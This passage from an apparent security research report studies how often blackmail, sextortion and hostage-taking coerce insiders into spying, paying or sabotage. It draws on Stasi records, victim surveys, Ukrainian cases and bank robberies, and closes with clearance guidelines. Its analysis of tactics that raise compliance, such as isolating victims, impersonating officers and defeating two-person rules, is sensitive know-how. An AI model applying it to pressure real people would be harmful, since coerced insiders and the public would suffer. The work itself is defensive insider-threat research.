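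An invented example shows how much these two effects can distort a count. Suppose the Stasi has 1,000 agents in West Germany and coerced 100 of them. The police expose 30 of the 100 coerced agents but only 90 of the other 900. Coerced agents are 10 percent of all agents but 25 percent of the 120 exposed. If 22 of the 90 who spied willingly claim that the Stasi threatened them, investigators will attribute 52 of the 120 cases, or 43 percent, to threats. To reach 70 percent, 54 of the 90 would have to make that claim, which is less plausible but still possible.

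The HV A's figure has the opposite bias. Officers filled in the records, and their regulations avoided the word blackmail. A Stasi thesis by Felber (1985) repeats the three bases for recruitment approved in the ministry's guidelines: positive convictions, personal needs and interests, and what the Stasi described as a wish to make amends. An officer who had confronted a businessman with proof of tax evasion could truthfully report, in the Stasi's language, that the man wanted to make up for his mistake. The officer also had little to gain from telling his superiors that a valuable source was working unwillingly.

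The statistics covered only sources still active in 1988 and recorded only the deciding factor named first for each. An agent whom the Stasi had blackmailed in 1965 and paid ever since might well have been recorded as interested in money. The count excluded agents who had quit, confessed or gone to prison by then.

Part of the gap is probably real, because the Stasi relied on compromising material much more in the 1950s and 1960s, when West German officials made their estimates, than in the 1980s. The true share for its West German agents was most likely well above 1 percent in 1960 and well below 43 percent, and it had fallen by 1988. The surviving figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

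### Prisons and other places with no way out

The Stasi seems to have used threats most often on people whose lives it already controlled. Müller-Enbergs ranks its informants by how free they were to refuse, with prisoners the least free, followed by soldiers, ordinary East Germans and then West Germans. A prisoner depended on the Stasi and its allies for his cell, work, sentence and release date, while a West German could go to his own police, who had no reason to help the Stasi.

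The jailers' control over the prisoner solved most of the problems that make blackmail unreliable. He had no doubt that they could carry out a threat, with no loss to themselves and no risk of arrest, and he had nobody to report them to. They could also keep a promise by moving him to an easier job or releasing him early, which a stranger with a video can't do.

In 1987 the Stasi department responsible for informers among prisoners awaiting trial recorded the motives of 166 recruits. It listed 55 percent as motivated by "reparations," mostly people who had withdrawn their applications to emigrate. Another 40 percent hoped for advantages such as early release, and 5 percent hoped for permission to leave for West Germany. The department listed no one as having acted under threat. But a prisoner who gave up his plan to emigrate and agreed to inform on his cellmates had plainly been under pressure.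 Counting the "reparations" cases as coerced would raise the share from zero to perhaps more than half.

Even in prison, informers often did not last long. In the late 1980s the Stasi used 68 percent of its cell informers for three months or less, partly because they were released or other prisoners found them out. Eleven percent refused to continue because they feared for their safety. Other inmates punished informers severely, so a prisoner could come to fear them more than the Stasi.

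One result in Hempel's survey doesn't fit this explanation. Before August 1961, an East German under pressure could escape to the West through Berlin. If having a way out matters so much, more of the informants recruited after the Wall closed that route should have felt forced. But the share who said they had joined freely barely changed, from 88.7 percent among people recruited in the last years before the Wall to 90.0 percent among those recruited after it. Perhaps few informants had seriously thought of leaving their home and family because of one conversation with an officer. People who felt trapped may also have been less willing to say so after 1961.

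### How many people received a threat

These figures are all for the share of spies who acted under threat. An official worried about a blackmailed operator needs to know what share of threatened people became spies. Calculating that requires the total number of people threatened, including those who refused, reported the threat or ignored it. Herbig's database and the German counts don't include that number.

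Five Americans in Herbig's earliest group spied solely or mainly because of coercion. The success rate this implies depends heavily on how many people were threatened, which is unknown. The table shows the rate for different numbers of people threatened, and what it would be if another five had also given in without being caught.

| People threatened | Success rate with 5 coerced spies | Success rate with 10 |
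|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

Blackmail is a very effective way to control someone on the top line and almost never works on the bottom line, and both lines fit the database equally well. Thousands of Americans served in Moscow, Warsaw and other cities behind the Iron Curtain between 1947 and 1979, so Soviet-bloc services had plenty of opportunities to threaten more than ten of them. But only those services knew how many they confronted, and U.S. government files would omit any American who kept quiet about a failed approach.

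About 28 of the 68 people in the earliest group had money as a motive, more than five times as many as spied mainly because of coercion. Money accounts for more of these spies, but that doesn't show it works five times as well as blackmail, because nobody knows how many people turned down a bribe, and some of the 28 walked into an embassy and asked to be paid.

A low share of recruits by blackmail is some evidence of which methods the services chose, and they knew about their own failures, which outsiders don't. But the HV A may have moved away from compromising material partly because of the risk to its recruiters. West German police could arrest an officer who threatened a man in Bonn if the man reported it, while an officer who offered money and was politely refused was probably safe.

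The Stasi did collect some evidence about people who refused to cooperate. Hempel interviewed people who had refused or had broken off between 1961 and 1966, and the 1973 study at the Stasi's law school examined files on candidates who had refused. Müller-Enbergs reports that in 35 percent of those cases, the file had lacked information that an officer could use to persuade the person. If historians could sort such files by the method of approach, they could estimate how often people refused when faced with blackmail and when offered money.

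Even that rate would apply only to the people the Stasi had picked. Its officers typically studied a candidate for a year or more before approaching him, and the KGB's instructors wanted someone who was ashamed of his secret and afraid of exposure. A threat that worked on half of the people chosen this way would work on a smaller share of operators chosen only for their access.

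## How sextortion victims respond

Sextortion victims are easier to study than people threatened by intelligence services, because researchers can survey them anonymously and read their online posts. Sextortionists also pursue whoever answers a message, so in one way their victims resemble operators picked only for their access more closely than the KGB's carefully chosen targets did.

### How many victims pay

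In the most recent estimate, 26 percent of sextortion victims said they had paid. The figure comes from more than 5,000 posts that victims wrote over five years on the Reddit forum r/sextortion. The South African newspaper Knysna-Plett Herald reported it in *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026).

Victims who described themselves as emotionally overwhelmed reported paying more often than those who stayed relatively calm (30.4 percent versus 12.3 percent). Fear probably makes victims more likely to pay, but paying can also make them more afraid, since a victim who pays and then gets another demand will write a more desperate post.

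People who post on a help forum are not typical of everyone who gets a threat. Payers are probably overrepresented, because a man who blocked the scammer and forgot about it has no reason to post. But posts can also miss payments, since someone who posts an hour after the first demand may still pay that evening. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

Figures for minors are harder to interpret. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, analyzed reports made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) from 2020 to 2023. Ninety percent of the victims detected were boys aged 14 to 17. Only about 9 percent of the reports described any effect on the victim, and 38 percent of those mentioned a payment, or about 3 percent of all the sextortion reports. The true share of victims who paid is surely higher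 than 3 percent, because social media companies filed most of the reports and often can't see what a child did next. It may be lower than 38 percent, because people are more likely to describe the effects of a serious case.

Thorn also surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, of whom 285 had been victims of sextortion before they turned 18. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) reports that 79 percent of the victims who faced demands for money "paid via payment apps." That figure more likely describes how the payers sent their money than how many victims paid, because it appears alongside figures for gift cards and cryptocurrency.

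*Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) analyzed the largest collection of victim reports, 23,705 anonymous accounts sent to Scam Survivors, an online support community, since 2013. The median demand was $700. The reporting form asked for the scammer's name, the website and the amount, but not whether the victim had paid, so the reports can't show how many did. About 73 percent of the victims described a step they had taken to block the scammer. Young people in Thorn's survey also sought help most often by trying to block the extortionist.

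The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, with losses of over $44 million, according to the Knysna-Plett Herald. The average loss was a little under $600 per complaint, counting people who lost nothing.

### Demands after the first payment

Extortionists often demand more money after a victim pays, but estimates of how often vary widely. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's 2022 *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion* found further demands in 93 percent of cases where the victim had paid. The figure was 55 percent in the newer analysis of the same forum and 27 percent in Thorn's study of NCMEC reports.

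The differences probably come more from how victims were counted than from how the criminals behaved. The NCMEC figure counts victims who paid but wrote nothing about what happened next as having received no further demands, and the newer forum figure may do the same. The Canadian figure may include only posts that told the whole story, which people are more likely to tell if the demands continued. A reasonable reading is that more than half of victims who pay hear from the extortionist again.

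None of these sources gives the share of victims who paid a second time, which would matter more to a blackmailer who wants lasting control. The Canadian analysts found that some victims paid "reputation management" firms, sometimes thousands of dollars, for promises to stop the images from spreading. Victims compared the firms' sales tactics to those of the extortionists.

### Threats from senders who have nothing

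Some sextortionists have no images. They send millions of emails claiming to have filmed the recipient through a webcam and asking for Bitcoin. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) collected 4.34 million such emails and traced payments to the Bitcoin addresses in them. They found at most 2,346 payments over eleven months, worth about $1.35 million and averaging about $576 each.

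That works out to one payment for every 1,850 emails, but the true rate per email was lower. A spam filter had blocked every email in the sample, so the payments came from people who had received other copies, and the senders must have sent many more emails than the filter caught.

The payment rate is higher per person than per email because senders write to the same people repeatedly. Cisco Talos (2019), the research arm of a network equipment company, found over a million sextortion emails sent to only 29,000 addresses, an average of 38 each. If that ratio held for the larger sample, there would have been about one payment for every 50 people. The uncounted emails would lower that rate, so well under 2 percent of recipients probably paid.

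More recent data suggest the scam still makes money. Kopriva (2025), in *A quick look at sextortion at scale*, checked 205 cryptocurrency addresses from emails sent between 2021 and 2025 and found that 28 percent had received nothing. The share was 40 percent in a smaller sample from the last year. Kopriva hopes the increase means people are becoming less willing to pay, but the same address can appear in emails to thousands of people, so the figures don't show how many refused.

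Senders often quoted the recipient's password, which in many cases they had probably taken from an old data breach. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found that senders who did this didn't ask for more money. A real recording is far more frightening than an old password, and about a quarter of the forum's victims paid, compared with perhaps one in a hundred or fewer email recipients.

Some extortionists use fake images or pictures of someone else. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 13 percent of victims had received threats based on a deepfake, and 23 percent had received threats based on someone else's picture that the extortionist said was theirs. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* gives a higher figure for manipulated images. About 11 percent of the 1,953 young people surveyed had experienced sextortion, and for two in five of them it involved digitally manipulated material. Neither survey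 shows whether people pay less often when they know the image is fake.

### Whom victims tell

Between a seventh and a third of victims tell nobody, according to most surveys, and few go to the police.

| Source | Victims | Told nobody | Made a formal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 3,189 adults in 10 countries, any abuse involving intimate images | 30.9% | 38.8%, to police, a safety agency or a website |
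| Thorn, 2025 | 285 Americans aged 13 to 20, sextorted before 18 | about 14% | not given |
| Ray and Henry | several surveys of young people and adults | about a third in one survey | 13% to 18%, to police |
| Knysna-Plett Herald | over 5,000 posts on r/sextortion | does not apply | about 8%, to police, an online service or a platform |

The best adult sample comes from *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025). In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries. The researchers asked whether anyone had photographed them naked without permission, forged or stolen such an image, shared one, or threatened to share one. Henry and Umbach (2024), with the same number of respondents, reported that 14.5 percent of all respondents and 15.7 percent of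 men had received a threat to share such an image.

Umbach and colleagues found that 38.8 percent of victims had formally reported their most significant experience, while Ray and Henry (2024), who reviewed 24 studies of sextortion, found that only 13 to 18 percent went to the police. The gap arises partly because, in Umbach and colleagues' study, the experience might have been a secret photograph rather than a threat, almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, and a formal report could be a request to a search engine to remove a picture.

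Another 15.9 percent of the victims in the ten-country survey declined to say how they had responded. If all of them had kept quiet, the share who told nobody would be 47 percent rather than 31.

Embarrassment is the most common reason victims stay silent. In one study that Ray and Henry reviewed, 81 percent of those who told nobody cited embarrassment or shame, and 68 percent feared the consequences of telling. A Mexican man told Umbach and colleagues that he had done nothing "so as not to be seen as weak," a worry that many servicemen would probably recognize.

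But young men do come forward in large numbers. Australia's online safety regulator received more than 3,300 reports of sextortion in 2025, and 86 percent of them came from males, according to The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025* (2026). Nearly half came from men aged 18 to 24, which is close to the age of the typical Navy victim. These figures don't show what share of victims report.

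### How often extortionists carry out the threat

The answer depends mostly on who is making the threat.

| Source | Cases | Threat carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2015 survey | sextortion victims | 45% |
| Ray and Henry | one study based on interviews | 40% |
| Ray and Henry | one survey of young people | about 25% had images posted online |
| Thorn, 2025 | 99 victims who knew the perpetrator offline | 33% |
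| Thorn, 2025 | 177 victims who knew the perpetrator only online | 8% |
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,837 reports to NCMEC that named a site for the threatened release | 6% |
| Knysna-Plett Herald | over 5,000 posts on r/sextortion | 1.4% |

The high figures come mainly from studies of sextortion by partners, former partners and people who wanted more sexual images. Financial sextortion was rare in Thorn's first survey, from 2015. A former boyfriend may publish out of anger, and he knows whom to send the pictures to. Strangers who want money have less reason to publish. In Thorn's 2025 survey, only 6 percent of perpetrators known solely online had distributed images or personal information, as far as their victims knew.

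The 1.4 percent figure is probably too low. Victims who post on the first night can't yet know what will happen, and some never learn that the extortionist sent the video to a relative. When images leaked in the NCMEC cases, they tended to go to close friends and family rather than to the public sites that extortionists named. Victims had feared a larger audience, but many of them cared most about these people.

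None of these figures compares victims who paid with victims who refused, so they don't show whether paying makes exposure less likely. The Canadian analysts concluded from the forum posts that cutting off contact works well. Several studies in Ray and Henry's review found that extortionists used the images to escalate, especially when a victim refused to pay. Both findings may be true if many scammers send one picture or one more message to apply pressure and then give up.

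In the earlier model of the victim's choice, which used invented costs, ignoring a demand for money made sense if the chance of exposure was below 5 percent. When the blackmailer is an online stranger, some estimates of that chance are below 5 percent and others are above it. These estimates describe scammers who had plenty of other victims to turn to, so an operator targeted for his job could not rely on them.

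### Deaths

Some victims kill themselves. In the South Carolina scheme, "several military members" died by suicide after inmates extorted them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The office gave no exact number, but three deaths among the 300 or so victims it counted would be about 1 percent, many times the yearly suicide rate in the armed forces. The true proportion was probably lower, because investigators are more likely to learn of a victim who died than of one who paid.

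NCMEC has counted at least 36 suicides nationally since 2021, and the Knysna-Plett Herald describes the dead as teenage boys. The count hardly changed between reports from 2025 and 2026, so it may be out of date. It is also a minimum, because it can include only deaths where someone found out about the extortion.

Many more victims think about suicide. Nearly 6 percent of the posts on the Reddit forum mentioned suicidal thoughts or being unable to cope. One in six of the NCMEC reports that described effects on the victim mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Extortionists encourage this despair. In 38 percent of the reports that included chat logs, they exaggerated the consequences or told the child that the images would ruin his life. They often reused the same wording with different victims.

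Investigators can establish that extortion came before a death, but not always how much else was happening in the person's life. In many cases, the timing and the messages leave little doubt that the extortion contributed. The US crisis line, 988, takes calls and texts at any hour, and Brading lists it for airmen alongside chaplains and OSI's program for victims.

### Trained adults with clearances

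None of these studies reports separate results for people who hold a security clearance or operate a weapon, a plant or a network. The count of service members who paid the South Carolina inmates doesn't show how often service members pay, because it leaves out everyone who refused.

The findings on boys may apply to young sailors better than the findings on women threatened by former partners do. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* (2026), a study of court cases, notes that sextortion is more often about money when the victims are adults than when they are minors, and that men are more often targeted with fake romances used for this. A 19-year-old sailor faces much the same scammers as a 17-year-old boy, but his salary makes paying easier. He also has a chief and a criminal investigator whose job is to help him, though he may fear both.

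The findings apply less well to a 45-year-old reactor operator. In the ten-country survey, about a third of adults under 35 had experienced some form of image abuse, compared with 13 percent of those aged 50 to 64. Older victims are therefore rarer in the data and may behave differently. They tend to have more savings and more experience of trouble, but also spouses, children and careers to protect.

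The military's pamphlets and briefings are meant to make people report sooner. Training should have that effect, but fear for their careers makes people slower to report. The OSI agent in Brading thought a discreet or even anonymous channel would make reporting easier. An anonymous survey of several ships' crews or a utility's staff could show whether training or fear has the stronger effect. It would have to ask everyone whether they had received a threat, what the sender wanted, and what they did on the first day.

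### What each response is worth to someone who wants an act

A scammer loses little when a victim freezes, but a blackmailer who wants an employee to leave a door open gets nothing from one who stops replying, however frightened. Because the employee hasn't reported the threat either, the blackmailer can still approach a colleague or try the same employee again later.

A blackmailer needs a victim who tells nobody and keeps answering messages. No survey counts these victims separately, and the figures for silence overstate how common they are, because people who told nobody include some who were terrified and some who hardly cared. When Umbach and colleagues invited victims to describe harms that weren't on their list, 74 percent of the 274 answers they coded described no effect at all. Extortionists in the NCMEC cases evidently worried about losing contact. They set countdowns and threatened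 to publish if a boy left the chat, which also gave him less time to ask a parent for help.

A victim who pays shows that he believes the threat and that secrecy is worth a few hundred dollars to him. The 26 percent who pay are probably an upper limit on how many would commit sabotage, but they may not be an upper limit on how many would do a small favor for the blackmailer. A trainee with no money might find it easier to photograph a page of a manual than to raise $700, so some people who do not pay could still agree to that.

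Victims can also pay and then tell someone. Everyone on the Reddit forum had told somebody, if only strangers, and many had paid first. A scammer keeps the money even if the victim confesses after paying, but a blackmailer who wants an act gets nothing if the victim confesses before carrying it out. The longer the task takes, the more time the victim has to change his mind.

A victim who tells the authorities alerts them that the blackmailer might approach others, while a friend may only advise blocking the account. If a blackmailer approaches a dozen operators at the same site and each independently has an 8 percent chance of reporting, the rate on the forum, the chance that nobody reports is about 37 percent. At 18 percent, the highest rate of police reporting in Ray and Henry's review, it is about 9 percent. The blackmailer can lower the risk by approaching one person at a time, but he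 then needs one of the first few to agree.

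## Whether people under threat carry out acts as well as pay

Nearly all figures on how victims respond come from cases in which strangers demanded money or more sexual images. There is much less evidence about victims told to carry out a physical act.

Military investigators have long warned that extortionists may go on to demand sensitive information or access to Army systems. The warning probably reflects one unit's judgment. The U.S. Army's *Army CID warns Soldiers to beware of 'sextortion' scams* attributes it to Daniel Andrews, director of CID's computer crime unit, and both the U.S. Army (2017) and Army CID repeated it in nearly the same words.

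There appears to be no public case in which a sextortionist got a US service member, or a worker at a power plant, water plant or network, to hand over secrets or let someone in. A sailor who refused such a demand could keep it secret, but one who obeyed would risk a trial, where he would have every reason to say he had been blackmailed. Peter Debbins, a former Special Forces officer, did claim blackmail, but by Russian military intelligence. At the trial of Bryce Pedicini, a Navy chief convicted of attempted espionage in 2024, prosecutors used bank records to show that he needed the money a foreign agent sent him through PayPal, according to Navy Times' *Inside the trial of a former chief convicted of attempted espionage* (2024).

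Insiders have sabotaged nuclear plants. In 2014 someone at the Doel-4 plant in Belgium opened a locked valve and drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. Bunn (2017) wrote in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* that two years later nobody knew who had done it or why, though a labor dispute was one possibility. Blackmail can't be ruled out, but nothing points to it.

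### Sabotage under threat in Ukraine

The nearest evidence of sextortion leading to sabotage comes from Ukraine. In March 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it and the police had detained a 14-year-old schoolgirl in Ternopil. According to its statement, *SSU and National Police detain 14-year-old enemy agent*, Russian agents noticed her looking for quick money on Telegram, hacked her phone, and threatened to publish her explicit photos. She built a bomb on their instructions and left it under a car beside the police administration building, where officers found it and made it safe. She was placed under house arrest and faced up to ten years in prison.

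She did far more than pay, but the photos may not have been the only reason. ZMINA's *Russian intelligence recruited a Ukrainian schoolgirl in the Ternopil Oblast* (2025) reports that, according to the National Police, the Russians had also offered her money. She was 14 and probably did not know the whole plan. The SBU says the Russians meant to set off the bomb by remote control and kill her along with passersby. Other couriers died that winter, and Babel's *A schoolgirl was detained in Ternopil* mentions an explosion in Mykolaiv that killed three servicemen and a woman carrying explosives. A handler who plans to kill the courier needs to keep her frightened only until she arrives, and she would be unlikely to obey if she knew the plan.

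In October 2026 the SBU reported a case that involved no intimate images. Two boys in the Kyiv region, aged 16 and 17, were looking for relationships in Telegram chats, and each met a girl whose account was fake. After the girls vanished, a man posing as an SBU officer told each boy that the girl was under arrest for treason and that he could face charges as her accomplice, but that he could "help the investigation." The 17-year-old set fire to several of a logistics company's trucks in Boryspil. The SBU caught him when he went to burn more, according to InternetUA's *Росіяни вербували підлітків через чати знайомств* (2026).

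24 Канал's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили подростков совершить диверсии* (2026) reports that he was also supposed to buy a box of screws and hide it for the younger boy, who would scatter them on a main road. The SBU stepped in before that happened. The handler had given each boy a small part of the work and, as far as the reports show, neither knew the other.

The South Carolina inmates used almost the same lie to frighten servicemen but asked only for money. The Kyiv case suggests that a false threat of prosecution can also get a teenager to commit a serious crime. However, the boy seems to have believed he was working for his own country's security service. Someone who burns a truck on an officer's orders may expect protection, but a sailor who unlocks a hatch for an extortionist knows he is betraying his ship.

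The SBU warned in February 2026 that this scheme was spreading. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's false flag tactics exposed* (2026) reports that the SBU's list of methods includes callers who pose as officers, threaten people with prosecution and demand money to close invented cases, and callers who press people into arson and terrorist attacks. Ukrinform's *Russian intel steps up recruitment of Ukrainians for terror attacks, SSU warns* adds that the callers use dating sites to collect personal details for the blackmail. SBU figures on how many people paid, how many set fires and how many hung up would do much to show whether callers can get acts as easily as money.

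Many Ukrainian saboteurs started without any threat. Six pupils aged 13 to 15 in the Odesa region burned soldiers' cars for easy money, and their handlers turned to threats and blackmail only when they tried to stop, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain six minors who burned AFU vehicles*. This resembles the Stasi's "fist-security" because the blackmail served to keep people who had already agreed. In Kropyvnytskyi, a man burned a council building and a bank branch after a handler promised him intimacy with a woman who did not exist, according to the agency's *SSU and National Police detain another six enemy agents for arson attacks*. Two friends aged 15 and 16 allegedly photographed air defense sites in Kharkiv for what they thought was a game with prizes, The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers*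 (2025) reported.

In LB.ua's *Я знав що це допомога росіянам. Шкодую. Це дурість* (2026), an SBU officer says he has yet to meet a saboteur who acted from conviction and that recruits fall only for easy money. The title quotes a 17-year-old from Kyiv who burned a soldier's car for 2,000 hryvnias, less than $50. The officer's claim that recruits fall only for money is too strong, given the SBU's own announcements about Ternopil. But a handler who can get someone to commit arson for $50 has little reason to go to the trouble of hacking a phone.

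None of these teenagers is known to have gone to the police before the arrests. Adults with better access to help did speak up. Euromaidan Press' *No bombs needed* reports that Russian agents tried to blackmail the wife of Viktor Dorovskyi, the SBU's chief in Odesa, with fabricated material, and that the SBU made the attempt public.

These accounts come from the SBU, a security service at war, which has good reason to portray Russian agents as ruthless and to scare teenagers away from easy money. Detained teenagers also have reason to say that someone forced them. The SBU announces the people it catches, so its cases leave out anyone who was threatened and called its hotline. Russian outlets tell similar stories with the roles reversed. Фещук (2026), in *Бывший военнослужащий ВСУ рассказал, как СБУ шантажом пыталась его завербовать*, relayed a former Ukrainian soldier's claim that an SBU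 officer drugged him, filmed him and threatened to show his commander the video. He said his father then smuggled him to a town where he waited for the Russian army. If this is true, the threat failed to make him an informer, and Ukraine lost a soldier because of it. However, the outlet, Vesti, belongs to the Russian state, and Russian security officers were holding him when he spoke.

The Ukrainian cases are still good evidence that some frightened young people will burn or bomb something when told to. But the targets were cars, trucks and a building that anyone could walk up to, and no one in these cases had a job that gave access to a control room or a weapon.

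### Bank staff whose families were held hostage

Trusted employees have carried out skilled acts under threat in well-documented bank robberies. OSAC, a security advisory body at the US State Department, describes a "tiger kidnapping" as one in which the kidnappers want someone to do something, such as open a vault or unlock an office after hours, rather than pay a ransom.

The best-known example is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast. Only two managers working together could open the vault. On the night of December 19, 2004, men dressed as police officers came to the homes of two employees and took their families hostage. The gang gave the two men mobile phones and told them to go to work as usual the next day. At the bank, the two men sent colleagues home early. One of them carried £1 million out in a bag as a trial run and handed it over at a bus stop. That evening they loaded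 crates of banknotes onto trolleys, covered them with old furniture and empty boxes, and told security staff that it was rubbish. A van collected two loads, worth £26.5 million in all. The two men then set the alarms and locked up, and one of them called the police at eleven that night, the time the gang had chosen.

They acted normally in front of colleagues and guards for a whole working day while their families were in danger. Fear evidently did not ruin their concentration, although the gang guided them by phone and they already knew much of the work.

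In Dublin in February 2009, a gang held a 24-year-old Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend, her mother and a five-year-old boy overnight. In the morning they sent him to work with a photograph showing the hostages at gunpoint. He showed it to colleagues, who helped him collect €7.6 million, and he left with it in four laundry bags. He told the police only after handing over the money. The justice minister complained that the bank should have called the police before the cash left the building.

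Some people suspected that both robberies were inside jobs. Police charged one Northern Bank employee, but the prosecution offered no evidence at his trial and the court acquitted him. Irish police arrested an unnamed bank worker in 2010. Such suspicions are hard to avoid because a coerced employee and a willing one do the same things during the robbery.

Criminals seem to coerce employees into helping with large robberies often. Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues (2015), in *The Perfect Heist*, studied 23 major heists and attempts for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. By far the most common kind of insider was someone who helped unwillingly, often because thieves had threatened to kill him or his family. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite an older RAND study of major crimes that found that such coercion often succeeded. The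 Sandia and RAND studies both looked at famous crimes and were less likely to include a kidnapping that failed because an employee called the police, so they are better evidence that coercion can work than of how often it does.

Gunmen have also used threats to make people take part in deadly attacks. In October 1990 the IRA held the family of Patsy Gillespie, a civilian cook at an army base in Derry, and made him drive a van with a bomb to an army checkpoint. The bomb killed him and five soldiers.

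There is no publicly known case of anyone taking a nuclear worker's family hostage to force him to act. However, in November 2015 terrorists linked to the Islamic State filmed the home of a senior official at Belgium's main nuclear research center for about ten hours. Their purpose is unknown, but Bunn thinks they may have planned to kidnap the family.

### Why hostage-taking gets more than blackmail

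The cases differ in how serious the threat was, how long the victim was under it, whether he had to hide what he had done, and whether he could get help.

| Person | Feared | How long the threat had to work | Had to hide the act afterward | Access to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Bank employees | death of relatives | about a day | no | within reach, but a call might have killed a hostage |
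| Ternopil schoolgirl | release of her photos | long enough to build and place a bomb | yes | free to tell a parent or the police |
| 17-year-old in the Kyiv region | a false treason charge | through two arson attempts | yes | free, but thought he was already talking to the authorities |
| Servicemen who paid the South Carolina inmates | arrest and disgrace | until the money ran out or they told someone | yes, but only a bank transfer | free, but many thought the police were against them |
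| John Vassall | prison and disgrace | about seven years | yes | a confession could have led to prosecution |

The invented figures used earlier for the victim's choice can show how much the gravity of the threat matters. Exposure did him 100 units of harm, telling did him 40, and the secret got out 30 percent of the time even if he obeyed. Obeying therefore carries an expected harm of 30 before he has done anything, so he will accept a demand only if carrying it out adds less than 10. Suppose instead that kidnappers hold his daughter, whose death would do him 10,000 units of harm. If he thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they will kill her if he obeys and a 10 percent chance if he calls the police, calling adds 8 percentage points of risk, or 800 units of expected harm. He will carry out an act that does him up to 800 units of harm, including the sabotage, which did him 60 in the earlier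 example.

The two victims also have different reasons to keep quiet. A man whose family is held hostage has to hide the act only until they are safe, which may be a day later. He can then explain everything, and most people will forgive him. The blackmailed man acts to protect a secret, and he has to hide both the secret and the act for good. If anyone investigates the act, the secret may come out anyway, and he will also have to answer for a crime.

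Time matters mainly because it gives people a chance to talk. The Northern Bank gang needed about 24 hours and spoke to the employees throughout. Handlers of Cold War agents who passed documents for years had to keep them willing, and usually added money or some other inducement.

People posing as police officers blackmailed the servicemen, recruited the Kyiv boys and came to the door in Belfast. Routinely checking officers' identities with their agency therefore protects people against both extortionists and kidnappers.

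### An unlocked door

Suppose a stranger with a compromising video asks a technician at a guarded site to leave a door unlocked during his shift.

Leaving a door unlocked suits the blackmailer in one respect, because the technician might hope to pass it off as a mistake. It also takes no skill, and he may tell himself that he is doing very little. If he opened a breaker instead, control room staff would see the change almost at once and look for the cause.

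The other conditions make the technician less likely to obey. He doesn't know who will come through the door or what they will do, and he can easily imagine someone being killed. He has until Thursday to think about it, talk to a friend, or read the pamphlet on sextortion in the break room. His supervisor and security officer are in the same building, and he may have a duty to report the contact. After the intrusion, investigators would ask first about whoever was on shift, so obeying would probably not save him from questions. The Ternopil case suggests that some people in his position would still obey, but no study has measured how many.

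Most of this would change if his daughter were held hostage. He would know the callers were violent, he would have hours rather than days, and he would expect to be forgiven afterward. Most parents in his position would probably leave the door open.

### What a second person adds

Some sites require two people for the most dangerous acts, so a blackmailer would have to coerce both of them, or the second person would have to fail to notice what the first was doing.

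The Northern Bank gang took two families hostage because opening the vault required two managers. Guards saw the trolleys but believed the story that the load was rubbish. The two-manager rule made the robbery harder, since the gang had to control two households at once, but did not prevent it.

A blackmailer with a video would have a harder time, because he needs a hold over two people who are on duty together. Suppose twelve operators work in pairs drawn at random, and he has compromising material on two of them. There are 66 possible pairs, so those two would share one shift in 66 on average. Both would have to stay frightened and silent while he waited. If each had an 8 percent chance of reporting him, the rate among the forum's victims, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15 percent. If each had an 18 percent chance, it is about 33 percent. Fixed pairs remove most of this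 protection, because the blackmailer can target both members of a pair.

The Dublin robbery shows a way around the rule that works for kidnappers but probably not for blackmailers. The employee's colleagues had no relatives in danger but helped because they saw a photograph of people who might die. A technician who showed his partner an embarrassing video would be unlikely to get help opening a valve. The partner would lose nothing if the video came out and could go to prison for helping, so he would most likely tell the technician to call security.

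Under a two-person rule, one partner can still fail to notice what the other is doing. People who have worked together for years may sign for each other or look away while a friend finishes a job. Bunn and Sagan list waived rules and too much faith in colleagues' loyalty among the common causes of insider incidents. The rule also covers only the acts it names. A site may require two people to open a safe but only one to lock a side door.

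Nuclear security experts may underestimate how often insiders act together. In a survey cited in Bunn's lecture slides, they generally thought a single insider was a credible threat but a conspiracy was not, although conspiracies were more common than lone insiders in the Sandia heists. Bunn recommends that security systems be able to cope with more than one insider where practical. Willing conspirators can plan a theft together for months, but two blackmailed strangers on the same shift would each have to hide their fear from the other, or admit it and then have someone to go to security with.

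## How clearance and reporting rules change the victim's choice

Two frightened technicians could go to the security office together, but each would first want to know how that would affect his career. For people with a US security clearance, the answer depends largely on two government directives. In the earlier model, which used invented figures, a small payment scored only 5 points better for the victim than telling someone. A rule that made telling slightly less harmful to him could therefore change his mind, if he knew about it.

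### What counts for and against a cleared person

Adjudicators decide whether someone may see classified information. Since June 2017 they have applied the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called Directive 4, to service members, civil servants and contractors. The Department of Energy uses the same standards for access to special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Of the directive's 13 guidelines, those on sexual behavior and personal conduct matter most to a victim of sextortion.

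The table applies the guidelines to the missile technician from the start of the report, who undressed on a video call.

| What he did | What can count against him | What can count for him |
|---|---|---|
| Undressed on a call with a stranger | Poor judgment; openness to coercion | It is unlikely to happen again, or no longer gives anyone a hold on him |
| Hid it from his family and command | Concealment that leaves him open to exploitation | Steps to reduce the blackmailer's hold |
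| Lied about it to a security investigator | Normally enough on its own to cost him the clearance | A prompt correction before anyone confronted him |
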